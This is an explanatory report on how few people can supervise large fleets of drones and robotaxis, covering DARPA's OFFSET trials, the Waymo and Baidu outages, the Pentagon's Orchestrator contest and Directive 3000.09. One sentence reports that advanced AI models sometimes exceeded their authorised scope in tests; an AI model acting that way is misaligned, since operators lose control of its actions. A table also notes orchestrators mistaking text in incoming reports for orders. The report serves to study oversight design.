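Nobody in the Guarded Swarms project has built or simulated the boundary guard in this example. The simulated board covered obstacles, tilt, battery and altitude. A simple circuit can detect that a drone is tilting too far, but a boundary guard needs a position, a map and a way to turn the drone around, because cutting the motors would drop it on whatever is below. The guard would therefore have to be a small computer with its own software. The boundary monitor from HACMS is a good candidate for that software, since the researchers proved it correct and put one on both aircraft. They ran it under seL4 alongside the other programs. Running it on a separate board would also protect it if the main computer's hardware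 failed.

The owner must then decide who can change the boundary. If a signed radio order can change it, a thief with the right key can move the boundary and then cross it. If the change requires a technician with a cable, both the thief and the owner need physical access to each drone. At one minute per drone, updating 10,000 drones takes about 167 hours of technician time, and a drone already in the air keeps its old boundary even when its operator has a good reason to cross it.

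## OFFSET swarms and Waymo robotaxis: how many machines one person can supervise

A guard on each drone can block some dangerous movements, but a person still has to assign the drones tasks, notice when they fail and step in. Military drones have usually needed at least one operator per aircraft, according to a DARPA statement cited in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 drones would need at least 10,000 operators. Between 2017 and 2021, DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) tested whether one person could direct 100 or more robots.

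### The last OFFSET experiment

DARPA wanted a small infantry unit to be able to send up to 250 small robots into a city. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each built a complete system from cheap commercial drones and rovers. They tested the systems in field experiments that ended in November 2021 in a mock town about 300 metres across at Fort Campbell, Tennessee.

Printed tags around the town stood for enemies, bombs, clues and medics. Some had Bluetooth transmitters that could disable a robot that came too close. The robots had to search the town, find the most important targets and secure them.

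DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that more than 300 robots took part when the two systems operated together. No single person commanded all of them. Each team worked in its own half of the town, and the Raytheon team used two commanders in the largest joint run. The most robots one operator controlled was 174, on the Northrop side, with 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. One Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*.

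Operators on both teams gave orders rather than steering the robots. Raytheon's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town, and chose a task such as watching a particular building. Software then picked nearby drones with suitable cameras, and each drone planned its own route. The commander could also press a button to start a whole phase of a prepared plan. Northrop's operator drew orders on a map. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes an opening plan that used nine orders and 14 drawn shapes to send out every available robot.

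Automation also took over the most repetitive work. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes. If 100 drones each need a new battery every 15 minutes, one has to return every nine seconds on average, and an operator recalling them by hand would have little time for anything else. Raytheon's drones could return on their own, and a drone with a low battery could signal for a replacement to take over its task.

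### How hard the commander worked

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports the measured workload of the Raytheon team's two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system, so they knew it far better than a newly trained soldier would. Each wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Every five seconds, software turned these readings and the noise level in the room into a workload score between 0 and 100, where 60 or more counted as overload.

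Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 were in the overload range. That is 3.1% (the paper gives 3.2%), or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise 100 robots.

Some periods were much harder than the average. On 16 November the team had to keep as many robots as possible moving in front of visitors. The commander normally waits for robots that block one another to sort themselves out, but this time began issuing orders to free them almost at once. During the first 35 minutes, 16.2% of the scores were in overload. The share fell to 4.7% after the visitors left.

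The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on the following day, when hardly anything was flying. The commander was trying to send orders to about 30 simulated robots over a radio network that kept failing. Faults seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the number of robots did.

Later in the same shift, the team launched its plan in the strongest gusts it had ever flown in, and the commander's display showed no reports from the robots. Drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky. The commander could not send orders until the reports came back, about four minutes after the launch. Two minutes later, the commander began recalling the remaining drones of that model. A workload score does not show that the commander could neither see what the swarm was doing nor stop it during those first minutes.

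The true share of time in overload could be higher or lower than 3.1%. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which was probably the largest part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, which can hide the moments when the commander had too much to look at. The noise meter also failed during every shift. But stress raises the heart rate, which probably made some scores too high.

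On the main measurement days, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical robots, and simulated ones brought the total above 100. A simulated robot needs orders like a real one, but it never blocks its neighbours or falls on people.

Adams said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that neither commander had felt unable to continue. In the study, however, one of them described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the robots. It assigned real and simulated drones alike, so the commander had to select only simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real drones. A software rule keeping the real drones on the ground would presumably have removed most of this work.

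### The other people

Northrop's single operator worked with a commander, who chose the plan, and an engineer, who watched the network and repaired robots remotely. A field operations officer ran the launch area with eight or nine more people. In total, the team had 12 or 13 people for 174 robots, or about 14 robots per person. Raytheon's commander also depended on colleagues, who changed batteries, watched for danger and restarted the network.

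Taranta and colleagues expect field staff to become less necessary as the technology matures. This is plausible for battery work, because machines that charge drones automatically already exist. Repairs may be harder to automate, because supposedly identical robots behaved differently and the team had to calibrate each one.

The 174 robots also did only the easier part of the mission. The ground robots could not navigate precisely enough to enter buildings, so the Northrop team mostly stayed in the first phase, reconnaissance. When robots failed at their tasks, the operator sometimes had no useful order to give, and other robots stood idle. A swarm that had entered the buildings would probably have needed more of the operator's attention, since robots clearing rooms have to coordinate much more closely than robots photographing roofs.

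### The fan-out formula

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise. Taranta and colleagues credit it to Olsen and Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with it. The 1 counts the machine the operator is attending to while the others run alone.

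If a machine can run alone for ten minutes and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 600/30 + 1 = 21. Each machine then needs attention every ten and a half minutes, and 21 interventions of 30 seconds fill that time, leaving the operator none to spare. If the operator also waits another 30 seconds during each intervention, perhaps for video to load, the interaction time doubles and the fan-out falls to 600/60 + 1 = 11.

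Group orders raise the fan-out. If one 30-second order goes to ten machines, each machine takes three seconds of the operator's time, and the fan-out rises to 201. OFFSET used group orders to exceed the limit of eight to twelve robots per operator that Taranta and colleagues cite from earlier research.

| Time alone | Operator's time per machine | Fan-out | Operators for 1,000,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
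| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 21 | 47,600 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds, plus 30 seconds of waiting | 11 | 90,900 |
| 10 minutes | 3 seconds (one order to ten machines) | 201 | 5,000 |

The last column counts only the people on duty at any one time. A week has 168 hours, so a fleet that runs day and night needs about 4.2 people working 40 hours each to fill one post. Keeping the first row's 47,600 operators on duty therefore takes a staff of about 200,000.

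Group orders stop saving time when machines fail individually. A drone stuck behind a wall and another with a bad sensor need different help, so the operator must again spend 30 seconds on each. Making the machines more reliable therefore helps more than making the screen faster. Adams made a similar point in the interview, saying that one person can supervise many machines if they recover from surprises on their own and need a human less than once every ten minutes.

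Giving orders by speech or text may be quicker, but it does little to speed up finding out what has gone wrong.

The formula also assumes that requests for help are evenly spaced, but machines in the same city can all run into the same problem at once.

### Waymo in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car could also send a request to a person at the company to confirm that it was safe to go.

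Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many cars sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that cars stopped in the middle of rides across the city.

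Waymo has not published how many requests for help its cars make or how many people answer them, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a company has 2,500 cars on the road, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes one minute. On average, about four helpers (2,500/600) are busy at a time. If the requests are independent, ten helpers are enough more than 99% of the time.

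If the traffic lights fail and every car needs help ten times an hour, the work rises a hundredfold and requires 2,500 × 10/60, or about 417, helpers. The fan-out falls from 600 cars per helper to six, even though the cars and helpers are as capable as before.

If the company still has only ten helpers, they can answer ten requests a minute, so each of the 2,500 cars gets an answer about once every 250 minutes. After each answer, the car drives for five minutes and then stands still for about four hours until the next one. A real power cut affects only some of the cars, and a company can call in more staff, so this is close to the worst case. But the waiting cars block the roads, which may cause more cars to send requests.

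Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. This is believable, because a hundred cars each sending ten requests an hour would keep only about 17 helpers busy, and a company could probably find that many people at short notice.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the jams. The company later began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By January 2026 it was sending this update to the whole fleet, according to Smart Cities Dive.

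The update removes many of the questions, but it also removes a human check. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* describes a choice between playing it safe, at the risk of blocking traffic, and driving through so that other cars can move. A helper who wrongly confirms that a junction is clear endangers one car, but a wrong rule about junctions where the traffic lights are out could endanger every car that follows it, so staged release matters here too.

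Using one answer for many cars could also cut the number of questions. A helper could confirm once that the signals in a district are out, and every car there could use that answer for the next half hour. Each car would still have to check for pedestrians and crossing traffic itself, because those change from one minute to the next.

### Wuhan, March 2026

A similar stoppage in China had a different cause. Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began to stall in Wuhan at 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police suspected a system failure, which apparently triggered the cars' safety stops.

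The Wuhan outage affected at least 100 Baidu robotaxis, a traffic officer said in The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu runs more than 1,000 in the city. GDN Online reported that the doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Police said nobody was injured. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions passengers stranded for hours and videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars.

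In San Francisco the cars worked, but too few people were available to respond to them. In Wuhan the fault seems to have been in Baidu's own system. Work piled up for people in both cities because somebody had to deal with each stopped car. If a crew needs 20 minutes to reach a car and move it, ten crews need more than three hours to clear 100 cars. A company that staffs for the average day will have too few crews when that many cars stop at once.

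A stopped car, like a stopped boat, gets in the way of the traffic behind it. A car that can still sense the road could pull over before stopping, which would make the wait safer for its passengers.

China's regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi licences after the outage, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses after Baidu Apollo Go*.

### Approval, veto or limits set in advance

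The work each machine creates for its operator depends on what the operator has to decide. The operator can approve each action before it happens, watch the machines and veto actions that look wrong, or set limits and let the machines act freely within them.

Suppose one person supervises 100 machines, and each begins one risky action every ten minutes. On average, a new action begins every six seconds. If the operator needs ten seconds to examine an action properly, he can examine only 60 of the 100 actions that begin in each ten-minute period.

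| | Approval of each action | Supervision with a veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | The machine waits | The machine goes ahead | The machine goes ahead within its limits |
| The 40 actions nobody has time to examine | They wait | They go ahead unchecked | They go ahead if the limits allow them |
| Typical failure | Queues and hurried approvals | A mistake that nobody notices | A limit that is missing or wrong |

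Approval appears to give the operator the most authority. It works well if requests are few and the machine can safely wait. Waymo's confirmation checks were approvals, and they failed when the queue grew. A drone with five minutes of battery left can't wait long for approval either.

An operator with a long queue is also tempted to approve actions without examining them. In a Georgia Institute of Technology experiment published in 2016, a robot guided 26 people through a building before a fire alarm went off and the corridor filled with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly minutes earlier. Trained operators at a screen might well do better than volunteers in a frightening situation, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who has seen a machine make mistakes will question its next proposal. An operator with 40 proposals waiting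 has even less reason to examine each one carefully.

A veto avoids the queue, but the operator has to notice the mistake in time. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. An operator watching a reliable fleet has a similar job, since nearly everything on the screen is normal.

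None of the OFFSET commanders' 12,181 scores fell low enough to count as underload, the state in which people perform worse because they have too little to do. But the commanders gave orders throughout, and robots often broke down. A night-shift supervisor of robotaxis may see nothing unusual for hours, so the OFFSET results provide little evidence of how well such a person would use a veto.

A veto can work well when a person has time to look. One team in an underground robot contest run by DARPA designed its robots to need almost no human help. According to *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), the team's supervisor noticed during the first event that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or positions. The supervisor's workload then rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the display.

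A veto also requires a working link. In the strong winds at Fort Campbell, the commander could not have vetoed anything until the reports came back. A machine can partly compensate by not starting new risky actions while out of contact, but jamming would then halt the fleet's riskier work.

Limits set in advance keep working when the operator is busy or out of contact. Northrop's map of the mock town left out some trees, so the operator drew no-go zones around them before the mission. The software planned routes that avoided the zones, and nobody had to watch each drone near the trees. But such limits only protect against dangers that someone has anticipated, so the operator had to know about the trees beforehand.

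So none of the three gives real human authority in every situation. Approval comes closest if the operator has enough time and independent information about each case. A veto needs the same, plus steady attention and a working link. Limits give real authority over dangers the operator foresaw, but not over others. US military policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and any of the three might or might not meet that standard, depending on the circumstances.

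An owner can combine them, using limits for routine decisions and having the operator approve only the few actions that would be hard to undo, such as an attack. If two of the 100 risky actions in the example need approval, the operator spends 20 seconds of the ten minutes on them and can use the rest to watch the other machines and veto what looks wrong.

The arrangement still breaks down if all 100 machines request approval together, because the last one then waits almost 17 minutes. The owner has to decide what a machine does while it waits, and how many may request approval at once before the fleet pauses new work. The owner can test these choices in a drill by having every machine send a request within the same minute and timing how long the last one waits.

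## From Replicator to the Orchestrator: the Pentagon's attempt to command mixed fleets

Waymo's cars all run Waymo's software, and each OFFSET team built one system for all its robots. But armed forces buy drones, boats and ground vehicles from many makers, and each maker usually supplies its own control station. An operator who wants one company's drone to scout ahead of another company's boat may need two screens and two sets of training. Since 2023, the Pentagon has been trying to put such mixed fleets under one operator.

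### Replicator's target and what arrived

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023. It aimed to field several thousand attritable machines within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China in the Pacific. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reports that Replicator missed a key delivery goal in August 2025, when the 24 months ended, and other press reports put deliveries in the hundreds.

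A few hundred machines would still have been enough to test whether one operator could direct a mixed fleet, but no results from such a test seem to be public. Since then the Pentagon has ordered far more drones. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of one competition. If each drone needs its own pilot, flying a tenth of them at once would take 6,000 pilots.

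### ORIENT and ACT

In November 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, chose seven companies for two software efforts under Replicator. Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* lists the companies.

ORIENT (Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology) was meant to keep drones in contact under heavy jamming. Its contracts went to Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI. ACT (Autonomous Collaborative Teaming) was meant to automatically coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of machines in the air, on land and at sea. DIU awarded the ACT contracts to Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero.

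Coordination software depends on communication links. Suppose a swarm of 300 drones loses contact with 100 of its members. If the software treats them as crashed and sends replacements, two drones may end up in the same place. If it treats them as still working, part of the job may never get done. Better links make such losses of contact less frequent, but the software still needs a rule for handling them.

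Almost all the public evidence on how well this software works comes from Anduril. The company said Navy operators had used its Lattice software to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds in an exercise. It also said one soldier had used Lattice in an Army test to direct several aircraft that found and destroyed a missile site. Both tests took place before the ACT award and involved far fewer systems than a fleet of hundreds.

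The closest thing to an independent result is the drone-boat collision off California in July 2025, which is discouraging. The Pentagon then paused an L3Harris contract, which may or may not have been the one for ACT. Either way, part of the problem was in the connection between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software, which is the connection ACT depends on. Before the awards, Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of DIU, had told Defense One that the short time for testing was a challenge.

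Commanders also want different amounts of autonomy for different tasks. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led US forces in the Pacific, said he would want a system on "full auto" against incoming ballistic missiles, but would carry out a complex attack "very circumspectly, because you're taking lives". An orchestrator that handles both tasks needs a setting for the level of autonomy, and somebody may change it by accident, as the operator on the dock did before the support boat capsized.

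### The Orchestrator challenge

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator's work, and Defense One calls it essentially the same initiative under a new name. On 13 January 2026, DAWG, DIU and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an orchestrator, software that turns an operator's stated aim into tasks for many different machines. DIU (2026) asked for software that accepts speech, text and touch and works with any maker's vehicles. The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty. A company that fails a round is eliminated, while one that does well can move straight to a contract for large-scale use.

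Earlier Navy trials had been much simpler. Defense One reported that one trial used about a dozen boats in basic manoeuvres and another used choreographed movements.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, DAWG's director, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the instructions to companies, including one telling vehicles to hold position, save battery and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

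That order is harder to carry out than it looks because it doesn't define a threat or say what the vehicles should do once one crosses the line. A trained sailor would know these details from the briefing or ask. Software needs them too, and if it fills them in with assumptions, the operator may not find out until something crosses Line Bravo.

The instructions also require the orchestrator to work over intermittent links and to show the operator accurately which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". The second requirement is probably the most useful in the document, because an operator who believes that a drone that has lost contact is still taking orders has no reason to try anything else.

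Descriptions of a related Pentagon experiment on 8 January, called Swarm Forge, differ on who chose the targets. In a video of the test, one drone leads three others that strike three simulated tanks. The narrator says that the leading drone will identify what to hit, which suggests that a machine chose the targets. But Auterion, whose software ran the swarm, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated them and left the details to the software.

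### What the AI companies do

OpenAI joined two defence companies that the Pentagon had selected for the contest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder names one partner, Applied Intuition, and reports that several defence officials also want to limit generative AI to translating commands.

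This limit is useful because a program that only translates cannot steer a drone or start a mission. But every later step relies on the translation, so a mistake there can send the whole fleet to the wrong place. If an operator of armed drones says "the truck by the bridge" and there are two bridges, the translator may in effect pick the target, even though it has no authority over targeting. This problem will probably arise in later rounds of the contest, which cover "target-related awareness and sharing".

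Other companies want the software to do more. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes an orchestrator from the start-up Scout AI. An operator can tell it to find a red vehicle, and it plans the search, sends drones to look and changes the plan as it goes. This saves the operator work but makes the result of an order harder to predict. The article relies on the company's own account.

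Google won a place in the contest but withdrew on 11 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, although Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a longer version of the Bloomberg article, adds that several Google employees on the project were disappointed. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the review.

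Despite the withdrawal, Google was willing to do some military work. In late April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Anthropic applied too, and judged that its proposal did not cross the company's red lines on autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered a ban on business between the Pentagon's contractors and Anthropic.

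An orchestrator built around one company's model can lose that model if the company withdraws or the government bans it. The owner can replace the model if the rest of the software is separate, but a new model may interpret the same phrase differently. The owner would therefore have to retest every standard order before trusting the new model with a fleet.

### Closed systems and open interfaces

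In a closed system, one company supplies the vehicle, the radio and the control software, and only that software can control the vehicle. The company can test everything together, and the owner knows who is responsible when something fails. But an army with ten closed systems has ten control stations, and it can't replace bad software without replacing the vehicles too.

An open interface is a published set of messages that any maker's vehicle and any company's software can use. Kumar said DIU needed "open architectures, government-owned architectures" because it was buying the software separately from the hardware. The US Air Force is taking a similar approach with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to *USAF’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026).

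Suppose a force has 20 types of vehicle and wants to be able to use any of four orchestrators. Without a common interface, engineers must write an adapter for every pair, 80 in all, and revise some of them whenever a vehicle or orchestrator changes. With a common interface, they need to write only one adapter for each vehicle type and each orchestrator, 24 in all.

Agreeing on what an order means is harder than agreeing on the format of the message. Two drones may both accept an order to fly at 100 metres, but one measures from sea level and the other from the ground below it. If they approach a hill that rises 120 metres above sea level, the first drone flies into it. "Hold position" is also ambiguous, because a boat can drift with its engine idling, while an aeroplane has to circle and burn fuel. The interface has to define what each order means for each kind of vehicle, and somebody has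 to test that every maker follows the definition.

Publishing the format does not by itself weaken security, because the keys stay secret. But an interface for a military fleet should make signing compulsory, whereas MAVLink makes it optional. The greater danger is that if many manufacturers use the same free program to read the messages, the same flaw could affect all their devices.

A company can also write all the adapters itself. NODA AI (2026) says its orchestrator works with vehicles from different makers without changes to the vehicles, and becomes more valuable to the military with each one it connects. This approach lets an army start quickly with the vehicles it already owns. But if NODA owns the adapters, the army depends more on NODA with each vehicle it adds, even though the vehicles come from many makers.

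On balance, the open approach suits a fleet that will keep changing, provided the government pays for the testing that the maker of a closed system would otherwise do. The July collision suggests what can happen when software from different companies is used together on the water without enough testing.

### A search order, step by step

Suppose that at 17:00 an operator with four drones and two boats says, "Search the bay from the pier to the lighthouse for a missing kayaker. Stay off the bird reserve, and finish by eighteen hundred." The order passes through seven steps, and each can go wrong.

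| Step | Possible error or false input | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Speech: software writes down the words | Wind makes "stay off" sound like "stay on", or somebody plays a recording of the operator's voice | Display the words, and accept speech only from a logged-in headset while the operator holds a button |
| Interpreted aim: look for a kayaker in one area | The bay has two piers and the software picks the wrong one, or it treats text in an incoming report as an order | Ask when a name fits two places, and accept orders only from the operator |
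| Constraints: avoid the reserve, finish by 18:00 | The software trades the reserve for a faster search, or somebody has altered the map | Have a separate program reject any route across the reserve, using a signed map |
| Task allocation: divide the bay among the vehicles | The software gives drones and boats equal areas, or a faulty drone reports a full battery | Calculate each finishing time separately, and compare the reported charge with recent flying time |
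| Operator confirmation: approve the plan | The operator approves without looking, or the screen shows a summary that differs from the real commands | Draw the map on the screen from the commands themselves |
| Execution: carry out the search | A drone loses contact while the screen shows it at work, or a false satellite signal shifts its path | Show when each vehicle last reported, and compare its position with the coastline on camera |
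| Record: store what happened | The log keeps only the software's version of the order, or an intruder edits it | Keep the original recording and every vehicle's own log, and compare them |

The allocation error occurs only in mixed fleets. Suppose the bay covers 12 km², a drone can search 5.4 km² an hour and a boat 0.9 km². If each of the six vehicles gets 2 km², the drones finish in 22 minutes but the boats need two hours and 13 minutes, well past the deadline. All six finish in about 31 minutes if the software divides the bay in proportion to how fast each vehicle can search. To do so, it needs each maker to report its vehicle's speed and camera range correctly.

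An error in execution could do more harm. If a drone loses contact after ten of those 31 minutes and turns for home, almost 2 km² of the bay goes unsearched. If the screen still shows the planned path, the operator may conclude that the kayaker is not in the bay.

Reading the order back in words would not catch the wrong pier, because "the pier" could mean either the one the operator intended or the one the software chose. A map with the search area outlined would probably reveal the mistake at once, but an operator with a long queue of requests may not look at it. If a bad plan gets through, a guard in separate hardware could block a route over the reserve, but it would not prevent a search of the wrong pier.

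Confirming this order takes perhaps ten seconds, which hardly delays a half-hour search. Requiring confirmation for every small correction, such as "left a bit", would remove most of the benefit of spoken orders. It makes sense to require it when an order opens a new area, lifts a limit or does something hard to undo.

A stop order should not need confirmation or interpretation. The operator needs a button that sends each vehicle a fixed stop message, bypassing the orchestrator in case it crashes or misinterprets an order. In a mixed fleet, every manufacturer has to support the same message, which is another good use for a common interface.

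There are no public figures on how often orchestrators misinterpret instructions. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says the contest's judges use live tests and consider whether the software reduces the operator's workload and works with a range of vehicles. Neither criterion measures misinterpretation, and software that guesses instead of asking the operator may even seem to reduce workload.

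A small error rate would matter in a large force. If 500 operators each give 200 orders a day and the software misreads 1% of them, that is 1,000 wrong orders a day. If confirmation catches 90% of those, 100 still reach the vehicles. The errors would also cluster around certain awkward phrases, because every copy of the software would misread the same phrase in the same way.

### Why a signature doesn't show that the software understood

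Suppose the operator's headset signs the recording of the search order. If the software then interprets "stay off the bird reserve" as "start at the bird reserve", the signature is still valid, because it covers only the recording, not the software's interpretation of it.

The orchestrator sends the drones coordinates signed with its own key, but not the recording. The signature would be valid even if the orchestrator had misinterpreted the recording.

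It is safer to have the operator's device sign the finished plan after the operator has seen it on the map. Each drone can then check that the operator approved these exact coordinates, and a faulty orchestrator cannot change them without invalidating the signature. But a search has to adapt when, for example, a drone spots an empty kayak. Nearby drones should then move closer, and waiting for a new signature would delay them. The operator could instead sign limits, such as the search area, the reserve and the deadline, and let the orchestrator change routes within them.

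The drones would check those limits themselves, so enforcement would not depend on the orchestrator. AI developers reported in 2026 that advanced models had sometimes exceeded their authorised scope in tests, though the models in military orchestrators may not behave the same way.

Even a signed plan shows only that the operator approved it. It doesn't show that the operator noticed the wrong pier.

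### The programme at the end of 2026

The Orchestrator challenge has taken longer than planned. Its rounds were to last six months, and companies had begun to learn of their selection by February, so it should have ended around August. On 19 November the Pentagon announced progress but no winners. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public when the challenge is complete. NODA AI announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for orchestration software in August, but its announcement does not mention the challenge or give test results, so the matching sum is not evidence that NODA won.

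The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who will use the software. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the first new command of its kind since Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress to establish the command and that a team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and the team's chief operating officer, also manages the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programmes and spoke for the Orchestrator in November.

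Under a memo of 30 November, the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. That would let work continue, but the command could lose its delegated powers when the defence secretary changes.

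The new command may not direct many drones in battle. *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, by the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, summarises the founding memo, under which the command will have its own budget and buying powers and support the existing regional commands. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each military service will also set up a component of the new command.

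A drone boat in the Pacific could then take its orders from Pacific Command and its software from the Autonomous Warfare Command, while a Navy crew maintains it and its maker writes the updates. In the terms used for KA-SAT and CrowdStrike, one headquarters would have the command link and another the management channel. If an update went wrong during an operation, someone would have to decide within minutes whether to withdraw it, and the officer commanding the operation might not be able to do so. The milestones Vincent lists cover careers, legislation and the choice of commander, but none sets a date for deciding who may update or stop the fleet.

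## Directive 3000.09 and the Army's security memo: what the rules demand and what a check found

The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the armed services and every Pentagon agency. It is an internal instruction rather than a law, so the defence secretary can change it without asking Congress.

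The directive applies only to weapons, and it excludes mines, cyber tools and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It also excludes unarmed drones, so a relay drone falls outside it even if fifty armed drones receive their orders through that relay. *Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That could bring scout drones and orchestrators under the directive.

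### What the directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or limit how many weapons one person may supervise, although OFFSET had already put 174 robots under a single operator.

Testing must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, which matters for swarms because drones that are safe alone can push one another into obstacles. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further input, and a drone with a jammed link can only break off.

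Each later change to the software also needs testing, to make sure it has not weakened a critical safety feature. But the Pentagon also wants weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly. These aims conflict if the enemy changes its jamming every two weeks and a full retest takes six weeks, because the drones in the field would always be about three versions behind. The directive eases the conflict by allowing automated tests and simulation, and letting the Pentagon's test office decide how much retesting a change needs.

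Operators need a display that shows which actions are theirs and which the machine will take, reports the machine's status, and gives clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained to use it. In California, a drone boat's operator accidentally released the safety lock on its self-driving mode. A boat that allows this would have trouble meeting these requirements.

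The directive also requires protection against "unauthorized parties", through cybersecurity and measures that make a captured device hard to alter. This protects less against a supplier such as SpaceX, which is technically authorised to switch off its own service. The directive defines failure broadly, to include jamming, spoofing, coding errors and enemy infiltration of suppliers. But minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing missions, and the directive does not quantify those levels.

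### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if somebody is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a group.

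Under these definitions, a Ukrainian drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would be semi-autonomous. A drone programmed to attack any armoured vehicle inside a defined area within 20 minutes would be autonomous, even though its operator chose the area, the time and the type of target.

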